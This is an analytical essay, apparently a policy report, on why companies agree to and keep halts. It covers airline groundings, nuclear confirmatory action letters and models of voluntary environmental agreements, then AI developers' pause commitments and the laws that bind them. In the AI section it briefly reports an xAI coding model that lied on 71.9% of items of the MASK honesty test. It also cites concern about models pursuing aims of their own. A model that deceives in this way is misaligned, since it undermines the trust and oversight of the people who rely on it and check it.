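The easiest explanation to reject is that airlines ground a type voluntarily because it is a small share of their fleet. Alaska grounded at least a fifth of its fleet, while the three carriers in 2019 kept flying a type that made up less than 5% of each of theirs. A small share makes a grounding less expensive, but it evidently isn't enough to cause one.

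Spare aircraft do not explain much more. United had plenty in February 2021, when the pandemic had cut its schedule. But Alaska had to cancel hundreds of flights, and UPS and FedEx grounded planes just before their holiday peak.

Passengers' fear cannot directly explain the MD-11 groundings, because the aircraft carried only cargo. In 2019, the American carriers kept flying the MAX even though many passengers were nervous about it. Fear may have mattered more outside the United States. Cayman Airways and Aeroméxico both suspended their MAX flights on 11 March 2019, though neither had had an accident with the type.

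The manufacturer's advice explains the MD-11 case well. FedEx, which had not had the accident, grounded its MD-11s the same night as UPS and cited Boeing's recommendation. In 2019, when Boeing was defending the 737 MAX, US carriers kept flying it. Alaska Airlines is the exception. It stopped within hours of its own accident without waiting for Boeing, perhaps because an airline whose own aircraft has just failed can recognize the problem without the manufacturer's advice.

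The effect of liability is harder to isolate because every airline faces it. If another aircraft crashed, lawyers for the victims' families would ask why the airline had kept flying the type. In March 2019 an American carrier could have answered that both Boeing and the FAA considered the aircraft safe. An airline loses that defense once Boeing recommends a halt. Fear of lawsuits may therefore explain some of the apparent influence of the manufacturer's advice, and none of these cases can separate the two.

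An order expected within hours clearly helps to explain United's decision in 2021 and may explain the MD-11 groundings, but it is a poor explanation for Alaska's. If Alaska had expected the FAA to ground every MAX 9 on Saturday, it would have had little reason to put 18 of them back into service that day. Alaska's grounding is therefore the best example here of an airline choosing to stop, and its return of those 18 planes to service shows how soon an airline may decide it has done enough.

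### Groundings that never happened

These episodes are a biased sample. All of them followed a frightening accident, and in each case the FAA eventually issued an order, which is partly why they are well known. An airline that considers a grounding and decides against it has no reason to announce this.

Some of these hidden decisions concerned the MD-11 and became public only because investigators looked into the crash. In 2007 a maintenance company found a broken bearing and a cracked lug on one aircraft. Boeing's internal safety board reviewed the case and decided it was "not a safety issue", because the other lug would hold if one failed. There is no sign that anyone considered grounding the fleet. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the first known failure, in 2002, and its representatives could not explain to the NTSB why it had treated only some of the later failures as reportable.

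Also, nobody who might have stopped the fleet had a complete list of past failures. The NTSB found ten earlier failures of this kind of bearing besides the one in the crash. Operators had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, including two reported to both, and had reported one to neither.

An FAA manager testified at the NTSB hearing that Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those lead to airworthiness directives. Most of the other 1,900 or more probably never came close to justifying a halt, but an unknown number may have led an airline to discuss one.

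A better test of voluntary groundings would therefore start with the warnings and then look at what each airline did. For example, in February 2018, three years before the Denver failure, a fan blade broke in the same kind of engine on a United 777 flying to Honolulu. The aircraft landed safely, and United did not ground its 777s.

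## Why companies keep promises that are hard to enforce

An airline that grounds its own aircraft has made no promise, and a reactor owner that breaks a confirmatory action letter has usually broken no law. Yet Edison left both San Onofre reactors idle for more than a year under such a letter. The most likely explanation is that the regulator could have issued an order instead. A company will accept a halt it dislikes if it expects the regulator to impose a worse one otherwise, and it will keep to the halt if it expects to be caught and punished for restarting.

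### Bargaining under threat of an order

The best-known account of this kind of bargaining is about divorce. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) noted that American couples probably contested fewer than 10% of divorces in court. The law still affected the rest, because neither spouse would accept a settlement worse than the one a judge would probably order. If the law gave a mother custody and the father two weekends a month, he would have to offer her something, such as money, to get a third weekend.

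A regulator's power to issue an order affects a halt in much the same way. The company compares the offer with what it expects if it refuses, including the legal fees and the uncertainty. Mnookin and Kornhauser warned that no existing theory allowed confident predictions of how a change in the law would alter a bargain. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later study of divorced men and women, called the law's influence on negotiations "an open question". The influence is probably stronger on a drug maker or a reactor owner, whose lawyers know what the regulator can do, than on a spouse who has never been to court.

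Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite applied similar reasoning to regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that a regulator start with persuasion and, if the company doesn't cooperate, move up a pyramid of penalties topped by the loss of its licence. They argued that persuasion works better when the company knows the regulator can revoke its licence. The NRC's possible responses when a company breaks commitments in a confirmatory action letter, from a notice of deviation up to an order, form a short pyramid.

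The economists Segerson and Miceli then modelled the bargain for pollution. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a regulator and a firm negotiate over how much pollution the firm will cut, and both can gain by avoiding legislation. In the companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), the economists found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both. How much the firm agrees to cut depends on how likely legislation is.

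### Two conditions

For a halt, the reasoning gives one condition for agreeing and another for keeping the agreement. A company agrees to stop if

**A ≤ p × M + L**

- A is the cost to the company of the agreed halt.
- p is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the regulator orders a halt if the company refuses.
- M is the cost to the company of the ordered, or mandatory, halt.
- L is the expected liability from carrying on: what an accident would cost the company in damages and legal fees, multiplied by the chance of one.

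Once it has agreed, the company keeps its word if

**G ≤ d × S**

- G is what the company gains by breaking the promise.
- d is the probability that the regulator detects the breach.
- S is the loss that follows detection, such as a longer halt, a fine or closer inspection in future.

Without L, the first condition is the standard rule in the economics of pollution agreements. In SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of course notes on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, the firm accepts a voluntary cut if its total cost is no more than p times that of the mandatory cut. The notes assume that each unit of pollution costs less to remove under an agreement, because the firm can choose its own method. Similarly, a company that chooses the dates of its own halt may lose less per day.

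Both conditions assume the company cares only about average costs. A cautious company may agree at a lower p, because it would rather accept a certain loss than risk a larger one. Its managers may also stop because they don't want to hurt anyone.

### A halt of 30 days or 60

Suppose a factory loses $1 million for every day it is shut, and the company faces no liability. The regulator offers an agreed halt of 30 days. If the company refuses, the regulator may order a halt, which would last 60 days because its inspectors would want more proof before a restart.

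The agreed halt costs $30 million and the ordered one $60 million, so the company agrees only if the probability of an order, p, is at least 50% (30 ≤ 60p). The daily cost doesn't affect this threshold as long as it is the same in both halts.

Liability makes a company more willing to agree to a halt. If continuing carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the company $600 million, its expected liability, L, is $12 million, and it will agree even if an order is only 30% likely. If L reached $30 million, the company would stop even if nobody could order it to. A manufacturer's advice to stop flying, as with the MD-11, can raise L suddenly.

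Competition has the opposite effect. Suppose some customers switch permanently to a rival as soon as the factory stops, costing the company another $15 million however long the halt lasts. The answer then depends on whether an order would also stop the rival.

| | Agreed halt (A) | Ordered halt (M) | Liability (L) | Order must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $30m | $60m | None | 50% likely |
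| With liability | $30m | $60m | $12m | 30% likely |
| With liability and a rival that keeps working under either halt | $45m | $75m | $12m | 44% likely |
| With liability and a rival that an order would also stop | $45m | $60m | $12m | 55% likely |

In the last case the company has a reason to wait for an order, because it would rather stop alongside its rival than alone. Anthropic has made a related argument about pausing while its competitors carry on. A regulator that can stop everyone at once, as the FAA can, may therefore find it harder to persuade one company to stop first, unless that company expects an order anyway.

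Economists have studied the same difficulty as free-riding, where some firms enjoy the benefit of an agreement without sharing its cost. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, were more hopeful. In their model, an industry must meet a collective target to avoid a tax on emissions, and some firms still have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride. The model is little help with a halt, because firms can cut their own pollution further to make up for free-riders, but airlines can't make other airlines' aircraft safe by grounding their own.

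Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when several firms negotiate with a regulator, the firm most opposed to environmental control essentially determines the result. If the same is true of halts, a joint promise to stop will be about as strict as its most reluctant signatory will accept.

### When nobody can check

In the starting case, with no rival and no liability, the company agrees to stop for 30 days and after ten considers restarting in secret. Restarting would save it the remaining 20 days, so G is $20 million. If the regulator found out, it would order the 60-day halt, so S is $60 million. The company keeps its word if the chance of detection is at least one in three.

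The chance of detection, d, is close to 1 for a power reactor or a cargo jet, but much lower for a clinic's promise to stop using a radioactive source. If d were only 20% in the factory's case, the expected loss would be $12 million and breaking the promise would be profitable.

Weak detection also makes companies more willing to sign. A company that plans to cheat after ten days expects to lose $22 million: $10 million from the days it stops and $12 million from the risk of getting caught. It would sign if an order were at least 37% likely, whereas a company that meant to keep its word would sign only if an order were at least 50% likely. A regulator that can't check on companies may therefore collect more promises but get less from them.

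Detection deters a company only if it expects the regulator to act. If the company thought there was only an even chance that the regulator would order the 60-day halt, S would fall to $30 million, and the chance of detection, d, would have to reach two in three to deter a breach. The reporting duties attached to a confirmatory action letter and the outside auditors in a consent decree both raise d. A decree also raises S, because a judge can punish a breach.

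The punishment may also come too late to deter a breach. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models agreements that, like most pollution agreements, are not legally binding. The regulator can respond to a breach only by asking legislators for a law. The firm complies only if the agreement costs it no more than δ times the cost of the later law, including what the firm would spend on lobbying. The discount factor δ (delta) is between 0 and 1, and is lower when the firm cares less about future costs.

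With halts of 30 and 60 days and no lobbying, δ would have to be at least 0.5. A company that expects to run out of money before it can be punished may have a δ close to zero. It might sign an agreement it doesn't intend to keep, just to postpone the order. Glachant calls this a "delaying" strategy. Xepapadeas (2004) also lists non-compliance by the signatories as one way these agreements can fail.

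One remedy is to divide the bargain into small steps. Mnookin and Kornhauser borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people who don't trust each other each want to give $1 million to the Red Cross, but only if the other does too. If they take turns giving small instalments, neither risks more than one. Divorced parents often do something similar. A father who pays child support monthly can stop paying if the mother blocks his visits, and she can make visits difficult if he stops paying. When the FDA lets a factory reopen one product category at a time, it likewise keeps control over the rest.

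### What the regulator will settle for

An order burdens the regulator too, because its staff must gather evidence and draft the order, and the regulator may lose in court. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) includes this burden in its model. In the model, the regulator can make a law more likely by working harder for it, but each further increase in the probability takes more effort than the last. The regulator will accept any agreement that is at least as good as the outcome it expects from seeking the law, minus the effort of seeking it.

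Suppose that safety requires the 60-day halt and that the regulator values every day of it equally. The number of days the regulator would give up to avoid seeking an order then measures how burdensome it finds that step.

| | Strong regulator | Weak regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of obtaining an order | 90% | 20% |
| Cost of seeking it | 4 days | 10 days |
| Shortest halt the regulator would accept | 50 days | 2 days |
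| Longest halt the company would accept | 54 days | 12 days |

Both regulators reach an agreement, but the weak one gets at most 12 days of a halt that should last 60. So a company's agreement to stop is poor evidence that the regulator is effective, and the length of the halt and its exit condition are much better evidence. Nentjes and de Vries (2011) conclude in *On Coordination of Abatement in Voluntary Agreements* that there can be no agreement if the threat is not credible at all, because the firm would save nothing by signing.

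A company can also weaken the threat before negotiations begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm that cuts some pollution on its own leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one, and the firm can then negotiate a weaker agreement. In the model, this self-regulation benefits society if the regulator can only use mandatory rules, but harms it if the regulator then negotiates. A company that stopped for a few days and fixed the most visible fault might improve its bargaining position in the same way. This doesn't always work, and the FAA still imposed a stricter grounding on Alaska Airlines' 737 MAX 9s.

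### Strength or capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. A captured regulator may have a 90% chance of obtaining an order and still settle for a two-day halt. A weak regulator would get the same outcome, but more lawyers and inspectors would help it, while a captured regulator might not use them.

Capture can also affect the legislators or officials behind the threat. In Glachant's model, the firm gives campaign contributions to a legislator, who adopts a weaker pollution limit in return. The firm faces that limit if it refuses an agreement or breaks one, so lobbying gives it less reason to sign and less reason to comply. Glachant also describes a model by Lars Gårn Hansen in which a politically biased regulator and the polluter can both prefer an agreement to the stricter law that a public-spirited legislature might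 pass. In *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (1997), Hansen warned that agreements which raise costs and leave society worse off "can not be ruled out".

The NRC rarely issues suspension orders, which could mean either that licensees give in because they believe the threat or that the agency avoids confrontations. Cases where a company refused or broke its word reveal more about whether a regulator will act. For example, the FDA's quick action against Ranbaxy's Toansa factory is good evidence that the agency was willing to use the order it held in reserve, at least against that company.

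The NRC's refusal test for confirmatory action letters is a useful safeguard, provided staff apply it honestly. To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting public interest groups see the information and take part in the bargaining. Friends of the Earth sought a similar role at San Onofre. An outsider with access to the evidence can at least ask why the agreed halt is much shorter than the one the regulator could have ordered.

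### Evidence from voluntary programmes

Researchers have tested voluntary promises mostly on pollution, where they can compare many firms using years of data. The results for promises without penalties are not encouraging.

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling after disasters such as the one at Bhopal in India. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not how much pollution to cut, and members assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

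*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) covers 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted the toxic releases that each facility reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by how dangerous each of 246 chemicals was, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

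Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly relative to their industry than non-members. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that membership made firms worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. Members might also have reported their pollution more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The industry as a whole did improve, with toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly half.

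In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative disputed that these findings still applied, saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme had outside verification. That is a fair point about the later programme, but by adding outside checks the industry also conceded much of King and Lenox's argument.

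*Reality Check* (2007), edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, compares seven voluntary environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their article in Resources, *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, reports estimated effects ranging from nothing to a 28% reduction. Four of the programmes show how much the designs differed.

| Programme | What encouraged firms to act | What evaluators found |
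|---|---|---|
| 33/50, for toxic releases in the United States | Publicity and the perceived threat of regulation | By far the largest effect of the seven, though one study found that joining raised emissions |
| Danish energy agreements | A tax rebate that firms had to repay in full if they broke the agreement | Reductions of 2% to 8% |
| Climate Wise, for American greenhouse gases | Advice and technical help | No effect distinguishable after two years |
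| German industry's climate declaration | At first, no incentive or threat from the government | Cement makers improved at about the same rate as in the previous two decades |

The energy and climate programmes typically achieved about 5%, and those with stronger incentives did only slightly better. Incentives had a larger effect on how many firms joined, and some programmes with large incentives enrolled nearly everyone eligible. This fits the first condition better than the second, since a threat or a tax rebate can make a firm sign without making it do much more than it had already planned. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer acknowledge that it is difficult to separate a programme's effect from what its volunteers would have done anyway. They conclude that such programmes are useful when mandatory rules are premature or will take a long time,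 but see no solid evidence that the programmes can produce fundamental improvements.

Later work is no more favourable. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides studied more than 30,000 firms and found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did worse than non-participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). The gap may partly reflect which firms choose to join, as in the chemical industry. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied Performance Track, an EPA programme, and wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2014) that agencies should recognise the "severe limits" of such programmes.

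Segerson's review of the economic literature, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management* (2013), is a little more positive. It finds that voluntary approaches can work in some contexts if they are carefully designed, but probably not otherwise. In *When Is Reliance on Voluntary Approaches in Agriculture Likely to Be Effective?* (2013), she concluded that they are likely to work in farming only with enough market demand, significant public money, or the political will to regulate if they fail.

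### From emission cuts to halts

None of these studies measured a halt, and a halt has no direct equivalent of the 5% figure. A firm can cut its emissions slightly and call it progress, but a reactor is either running or shut down. Outsiders can often see which, so the second condition is easier to meet for a halt than for an emission cut. The first is probably harder, because a complete stop costs much more than a slightly cleaner process. Many voluntary programmes also had no regulator that could turn a promise into an order, as the NRC can, so their poor results are a better guide to promises without that backing.

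The programmes are most relevant to what companies do during a halt. Neighbours can see that a factory is closed, but not whether its managers have retrained the staff or stopped falsifying tests. Those promises resemble those in Responsible Care, which firms could adopt on paper and neglect in practice. Without independent checks, a company may therefore stop as promised but cut corners on the repairs it needs to restart.

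The nuclear industry's own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is a closer comparison. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation had reduced the economic competition between them. It also had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

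## What AI developers have promised about pausing, and what binds them

The nuclear operators in INPO knew that the NRC could shut down their reactors. No American regulator had similar power over AI developers when they began publishing pause commitments in September 2023, and each company wrote its own terms. California, New York and the European Union have since given some of these commitments legal force, but a developer can still rewrite its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

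### The parts of a pause commitment

Outsiders can hold a developer to a pause commitment only if it settles five things:

- the trigger, meaning the test result or event that starts the pause;
- who judges whether the trigger has occurred;
- what stops, which could be training, release, use inside the company, or all three;
- the exit condition;
- who may amend the commitment, and how much notice they must give.

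Suppose a developer promises to stop training if an outside tester finds that its model can break into well-defended networks. It also promises to resume only when the same tester confirms that new safeguards work, and to give three months' notice of any change. Everyone would know when the pause should begin and end.

Developers' published policies are much looser. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine had conditions for halting deployment (releasing a model or putting it to use), and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for updating their policies.

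The developer usually decides whether its own trigger for pausing has been met, and even a numerical trigger leaves room for argument. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

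OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said the rating required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

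### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No fixed capability level. A promise to delay applies if Anthropic leads its rivals and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | A model reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in a field such as cybersecurity | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" |
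| Who judges | Anthropic's leaders | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |
| What stops | Development or deployment, as Anthropic thinks necessary | Deployment at "High", and further development at "Critical" | Deployment, and possibly further development |
| Exit condition | Anthropic's judgement that it can go on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mitigations that Google considers adequate |
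| Who may amend | Anthropic, which publishes a log of changes | OpenAI | Google |

OpenAI's policy has the clearest trigger of the three, but the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). It had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level, in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, after pausing some of its work, the company had said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI was revising a rule meant to restrain it just as the rule became burdensome, though it was also adding stronger monitoring, and a company may have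 good reasons to revise a rule that it is using for the first time.

### How Anthropic made its promise and withdrew it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and deployment rules for more dangerous models. Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build larger models before it could meet the rules for the next level. The May 2025 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

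Other developers made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The Seoul commitments had no enforcement mechanism, and xAI published its full policy six months after the deadline.

Anthropic adjusted its own policy several times before it removed the pause commitment. In October 2024 it reported small lapses in the first year, including one set of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic said the lapses had posed minimal risk, and that it had learned the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The policy's new version lengthened the interval between tests from three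 months to six. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind and introduced two kinds of document in its place. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out detailed goals for safety work, and a Risk Report estimates the danger from the company's models. Outside experts review some of the Risk Reports.

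Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. In April it clarified that it could still impose pauses "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", which any company can do without a policy. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. Anthropic describes the policy as "voluntary". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes that include new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps to develop biological and chemical weapons.

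Anthropic has dropped its fixed promise to stop but kept a form of reporting, which is the only binding part of a confirmatory action letter. However, the NRC can order a shutdown, while readers of a Risk Report can do little more than criticise it.

### Would a lone pause make AI more dangerous?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the world could end up less safe than if it had continued. It argued in version 3.0 that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, while the one that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could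 slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic claims that a pause by one developer alone can do harm as well as cost money. An airline could not make quite the same argument. When UPS grounded its MD-11s, its rivals could supply the capacity it lost, but the grounding did not make anyone else's aircraft more dangerous.

The argument depends on the company's own models adding little to the total risk. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that under version 3.0 Anthropic is willing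 to reach such a threshold first. He thought the company was arguably already in the lead. A leader's next model adds more to the risk than a follower's, so the argument is weakest for the leading company, which is also the most likely to need it.

The argument also assumes that rivals would not slow down in response. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives some reason to doubt this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes how other companies become interested in a responsible practice once job candidates start choosing Anthropic because of it. But a long pause is much more expensive than most such practices, and there is little evidence that competitors would copy one.

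The argument is troubling mainly because any leading developer can use it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and it proposes common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work. If all developers accept the argument and no common rule exists, none of them makes a firm promise, however worried they are.

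Despite the argument, both companies have sometimes stopped alone. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, and in November Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Both halts were fairly short, and each company could end its own at any time. Anthropic's 2023 promise could have required a pause of unknown length, which the company could have ended only by meeting its own safety standard or changing the policy.

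### Was it a broken promise?

Critics of the change rely partly on how Anthropic's employees had described the policy. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic in advance. He thinks the company benefited greatly because the policy reassured people who would otherwise have objected to its work.

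Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable. He argues that it should never have made the promise, and that people should hold it to account for breaking it. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and adds that the reversal makes it harder for developers and governments to trust each other's commitments in future.

The main reply is that the policy always allowed for revision. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside the company, argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding commitments well. He also says the old rules put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He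 doesn't believe the company gave in to this pressure.

Karnofsky's point about pressure is good, and it applies to any promise whose maker also decides whether the trigger has been met. Having an outsider decide would have reduced the problem while keeping the pause. The reply about revision is partly right, because Anthropic reserved the power to change its policy and announced the change openly. But people reasonably understood a "commitment to pause" to mean that the company would make a sacrifice if the trigger was met. Anthropic withdrew that commitment before it had caused a pause, so critics are justified in calling it broken in the ordinary sense of the word.

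Anthropic credits the policy with improving the company's safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. Legislators in California and New York then used those policies as the basis for their laws.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not require a promise to pause, but if a developer includes one and then breaks it, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

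A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore delete a promise to pause and release the model before disclosing the change.

Anthropic has limited its exposure further by writing two documents. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stays outside the law. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A promise to pause that appears only in the voluntary document is much harder for the attorney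 general to enforce.

The fine is also too small to deter companies of this size much on its own. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million in less than half an hour. If a week's delay cost it just 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose nearly $4 million, more than the fine for one violation. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might allege several violations.

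### New York and a possible federal override

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law lets an official order a developer to stop training.

The federal government may try to displace both laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override such laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. Neither the order nor the recommendation can override a state law without action by the courts or Congress.

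Washington has relied on another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. None of these four layers includes an agreed trigger for a pause. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future laws, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

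### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is a general promise to pause, although the developer makes the first judgement.

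Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Among the powers in the laws described here, this is the closest to an order held in reserve.

The Act has a provision similar to the confirmatory order. If a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. If it did this with a developer's offer to delay a release in Europe, the developer could no longer withdraw the promise on its own.

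These powers apply to models offered in the EU, so the Commission could keep a model off the European market more easily than it could stop a training run in California. The developer could still use the model internally, where some of the most serious risks may arise.

### When breaking a promise becomes deception

Laws against deception can apply to voluntary promises too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers about something important to them. SB 53 separately forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

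The FTC and California could both have a good case against a developer that announces it has paused training but secretly continues. They would have a much weaker case against a developer that announces it no longer intends to pause, because it has told the truth. To challenge Anthropic's 2023 promise, they would have to show that Anthropic misled people when it made the promise, but Anthropic had said from the beginning that it might revise the policy.

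Investors may soon have a similar remedy. A company that sells shares to the public can face lawsuits if it misleads buyers about something important, which could include its safety policy. But companies usually avoid such lawsuits by disclosing the risk. Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits but doesn't make a pause more likely.

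### If the promise changed tomorrow

A developer that openly rewrites its promise before acting is in a much safer legal position than one that breaks it.

| Who could act | If the developer broke the promise | If the developer rewrote it first |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Sue for up to $1 million per violation, if the promise is in the framework that SB 53 requires | Sue only if the developer failed to publish the change and its reasons, or misled the public |
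| New York's attorney general, from 2027 | Sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Little, if the developer disclosed the change properly |
| European Commission | Fine the developer, or restrict or withdraw the model in the EU | The same, if the developer no longer meets its duties under the AI Act |
| FTC | Act against deceptive statements | Little, if the developer was open about the change |
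| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Request an outside review, or use its votes to change the board | The same |

Anthropic's employees can also report breaches of its policy through a procedure that the company expanded in February 2026, and it has promised not to retaliate against those who do. The procedure is useful mainly against secret breaches, because employees would have nothing to reveal if the company changed the policy openly.

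Under a confirmatory action letter, the regulator writes down the terms, and the company must tell it of any change in advance. An AI developer writes its own terms, and SB 53 lets it explain a change up to 30 days after making it. Even the notice that Anthropic gave in February 2026 would have been of limited use to American regulators, since none had an order ready to issue in response.

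## AI halts of 2026 that were chosen, requested or ordered

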